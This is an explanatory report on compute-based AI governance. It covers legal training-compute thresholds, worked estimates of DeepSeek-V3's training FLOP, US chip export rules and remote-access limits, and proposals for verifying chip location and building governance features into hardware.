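- A few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

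They also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

Governments now use compute to govern AI in two main ways. AI laws place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain number of FLOP, and export controls restrict who can buy or use chips above a certain speed.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
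|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate text, images or video | Developer must document the model | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
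| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines, not from the Act. The European Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). At 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the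 original training run.

These thresholds apply only to expensive projects. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million GPU hours on H800s running at 35% of peak speed, which would cost $16 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Reaching 10²⁶ would cost ten times as much.

### Counting the compute behind DeepSeek-V3

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two methods of estimating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware:

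- architecture: FLOP = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens
- hardware: FLOP = accelerator hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The six in the first formula is the approximate number of operations that training needs per weight per token. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%.

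The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the numbers needed to test the two methods against each other. The first method gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). The second gives at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 2.664 million GPU hours at the H800's peak BF16 speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 35%.

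| Assumption | Estimated FLOP | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion weights per token | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| DeepSeek's own figure of 250 billion FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% |
| GPU hours, 44% of BF16 peak | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| GPU hours, 35% of FP8 peak | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |
| GPU hours, 100% of BF16 peak | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 95% |
| GPU hours, 100% of FP8 peak | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190% |
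| All 671 billion weights for every token | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 600% |

DeepSeek's own figure gives a higher total than the rule of six, mainly because the rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another. The 44% is the higher of DeepSeek's two utilisation figures and counts some operations that the model doesn't need. All three estimates put V3 well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The highest is about 27% above the lowest, so even in this well-documented case the estimates differ by most of the permitted error.

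The 35% utilisation figure comes from dividing one method's result by the other's, so it is not independent evidence. An outsider who knew only the GPU hours would have to guess the utilisation, and guesses between 30 and 50% would give totals from 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number format makes V3's total compute harder to estimate. The thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so using FP8 doesn't change the true total. But the H800's peak speed doubles in FP8, so an auditor who assumed FP8 throughout and kept the 35% utilisation figure would get twice the true total. V3's utilisation was only about 17% of the FP8 peak.

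The error is even larger when the chip is undisclosed. Suppose a developer reports 2.664 million accelerator hours without naming the chip, and the auditor assumes 35% utilisation in BF16. If the chips were A100s, which peak at 312 trillion FLOP per second, the total would be about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they were B200s, which peak at about 2,250 trillion, it would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴. For a mixture of chips, the auditor needs the hours and utilisation of each type. The auditor also can't assume that utilisation is the same across makers. Huawei's engineers reported 30% for their large Ascend training run.

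The rules also have to specify which computation counts. Extending V3 to longer texts and then post-training it added 124,000 GPU hours, less than 5% of what pre-training used. The distinction between total and active weights matters far more, because applying the rule of six to all 671 billion weights would put V3 at six times the threshold instead of a third of it.

All reasonable estimates for V3 lead to the same legal result, but estimates for a larger model could lead to different ones. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a 30% margin of error can't tell whether its model is above or below the EU threshold.

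### Does training compute measure danger?

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. The link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model with fine-tuning, tools or more computation at inference, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a risk score that combines compute with other measures.

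V3 supports her argument. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched the leading models of its time with a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption and about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Using more compute also costs more, so the filter spares small companies. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

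The EU's version is close to this. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May note, and it can designate a model below the threshold. California's law does not cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable it is. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to California's rule than to the EU's.

A filter of this kind works only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train, and inference weakens that assumption. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, models did better when they could use more tokens. A 100-million-token attempt with a model like V3 takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, assuming two operations per weight and ignoring the extra work for long texts. That is less than 1/400,000 of V3's training compute, and training thresholds don't count it. Training compute is also harder to count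 for reasoning models, because they learn from answers they write themselves. The rule of six covers learning from a token but not writing it, which takes about two more operations per weight. Developers may also discard many of the answers, and the rule misses the compute used to write them.

Distillation trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), so the student gains abilities without repeating the compute used to create them. DeepSeek used distillation to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of its R1 series, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the improvement as notable. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or 0.2% of its total training GPU hours. A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but thousands of small models trained on a large model's answers would then also cross the compute threshold.

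Training over several sites has been less of a problem so far. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model in the EU, but it is about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the total compute, but it makes the training harder to see from outside and responsibility harder to assign, since no single participant did most of the work.

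The largest open-weight models are becoming large enough to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would pass it after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3 was trained on.

### How export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The original test combined a chip's speed with its interconnect speed. Nvidia complied by slowing the interconnect in the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect test, which brought the H800 under the controls.

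The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP:

- TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The total processing performance (TPP) of an H100 or H200 in BF16 is 989 teraFLOP/s × 16 bits, or about 15,800. In FP8 the chip is twice as fast but each number has half as many bits, so the result is the same. TPP therefore avoids the number-format problem that affects FLOP estimates. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

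In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy for China. Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the limit. The exporter must meet several conditions:

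1. Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers, and their combined TPP must be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
2. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give the Bureau a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
3. A company that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
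4. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm its TPP, memory and interconnect figures.

The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or the sale, apart from its fee. American law sets no rule this strict for the embedded evaluators who examine AI models.

The relaxation has had limited effect. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* notes that Chinese authorities also had to approve H200 imports. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

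### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports an unproven social media claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy.

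A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

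The limit applies to computing speed, not total computation, so it slows large training runs more than it prevents them. A customer that stayed just below it could repeat V3's 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training in about 148 days. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation would take around 15 months.

A customer might also try to rent a few hundred chips at each of several sites. To prevent this, the rule counts together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. It isn't obvious whether separate companies' data centres would count as linked if their only connection was a customer's training program that exchanged updates every half hour, as a program using a method like DiLoCo could.

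The rule also covers chips already sold. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts providing this much capacity to a restricted customer. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide information counts as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

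Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the chips are for an American company that meets certain conditions. A regulator or university in one of those countries that wants to test a very large open-weight model independently may have to wait for a licence to buy the 16 or so accelerators the model needs, though it could still rent them from an American-run data centre.

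The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A data centre operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

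Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said it showed that America was serious about loopholes China had exploited for years, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion that departed from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures". The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Similarly, the company has long argued that selling directly to China benefits America.

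Nvidia has a large commercial interest in that argument, but there is some evidence for it. Ríos and colleagues found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips alongside Nvidia's. They also cite Epoch AI data in which American chips are still improving faster than Chinese ones. So far, the controls have coincided with a more varied chip supply in China, but not with Chinese chips catching up in speed. Nobody can say how much of the shift to domestic chips would have happened without the controls.

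### Checking where a chip is

Export licences are of little use if buyers secretly send the chips elsewhere. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling AI chips to China, including three accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth. Officials have also looked into Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia's chips in two years. The company denies that it diverted any of them to China.

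The Chip Security Act would respond by having the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would have to report credible signs of diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, along with two related measures:

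- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over export policy. It also has provisions on remote access.
- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had helped draft the bills but had not endorsed them.

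One proposed method of checking location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, as in attestation, and the server times the reply:

- maximum distance = ½ × speed of light × reply time

A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 600 km away. A chip in Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so its reply to a server there takes at least about 25 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted the key, but a slow reply proves little because a busy network also causes delays.

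Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in December 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of their processors for government audits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this, and the company's new openness to export limits, as a notable change. The announcement weakens the objection that tracking can't be done, though the requirement would be harder to enforce on smugglers than on known customers, because smugglers have a strong incentive to remove the software.

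Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the GPU is still where its owner says it is. A location check would catch smuggling, but enforcing the remote-access rule depends on the data centre's records about its customers.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

Researchers have proposed chips that record information about training as well as reveal their location. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's account of the run. If the inspector can find the chip, its records might also reveal a run that the developer never mentioned, which checks on declared runs do not cover.

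*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2024) examines two ways of limiting how AI chips are used. In one, a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence, which the issuer must renew regularly. In the other, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. The group could be large enough to run a model but too small to train a frontier one, because training depends heavily on the interconnect between chips. But DeepSeek's work on V3 and methods like DiLoCo suggest that better software could weaken this limit.

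Nvidia opposed mandatory controls built into chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). It argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. The Chinese government also objects. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for tracking features in chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company made for China.

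These objections are weaker against a chip that only signs a message about its location than against one that someone can switch off remotely. But the Chinese reaction suggests a problem with both, because foreign customers who believe that the American government can monitor or disable their chips have another reason to buy from someone else.

### When the chips come from several makers

AI hardware comes from several makers, though much of this debate treats it as if it were all Nvidia's. For their survey, Ríos and colleagues had to look for signs of 14 chip makers, seven of them Chinese. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic both have public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. A mixed supply affects each kind of rule differently.

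| Measure | What it covers now | What a mixed supply would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold in FLOP | Any chip | Hours, peak speed and utilisation for each type |
| Export limit in TPP | Chips under American export law | A reliable rating for each type |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia chips at some foreign cloud companies | Similar systems from other makers |
| Bit-exact checks of inference | Nvidia chips, in published tests | A separate emulator for each family |
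| Built-in limits on use | Proposals only | Cooperation from every important maker |

Measures that rely on numbers adapt best to developers using several kinds of chips. A developer that trains on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips can add up its FLOP across all three, and a regulator can ask for the breakdown. Google and Amazon run many of their own chips in their own data centres, so an inspector may get much of the information from two companies instead of tracing individual chips around the world.

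If only Nvidia's chips report their location or block certain work, a developer can avoid oversight by using another brand. American law could require the same features of AMD, Google and Amazon, but not of Huawei. American licences and tracking do not cover a Chinese developer that trains on Huawei's Ascend chips in China, although the Match Act could slow the manufacture of those chips.

The same limit affects any future agreement between rival countries. Cankaya designed bit-exact checking for cases where one government has to verify another's claims about its AI computing and can't trust its machines. But the emulator Cankaya built for it covers only Nvidia's chips. To check a Chinese data centre full of Ascend chips, inspectors would need to know how those chips round and add numbers. That information would have to come from Huawei or from tests like those researchers have run on Nvidia's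 and AMD's chips. Inspectors would need physical access to Ascend chips to run the tests, and probably the Chinese government's permission to use what they learned.
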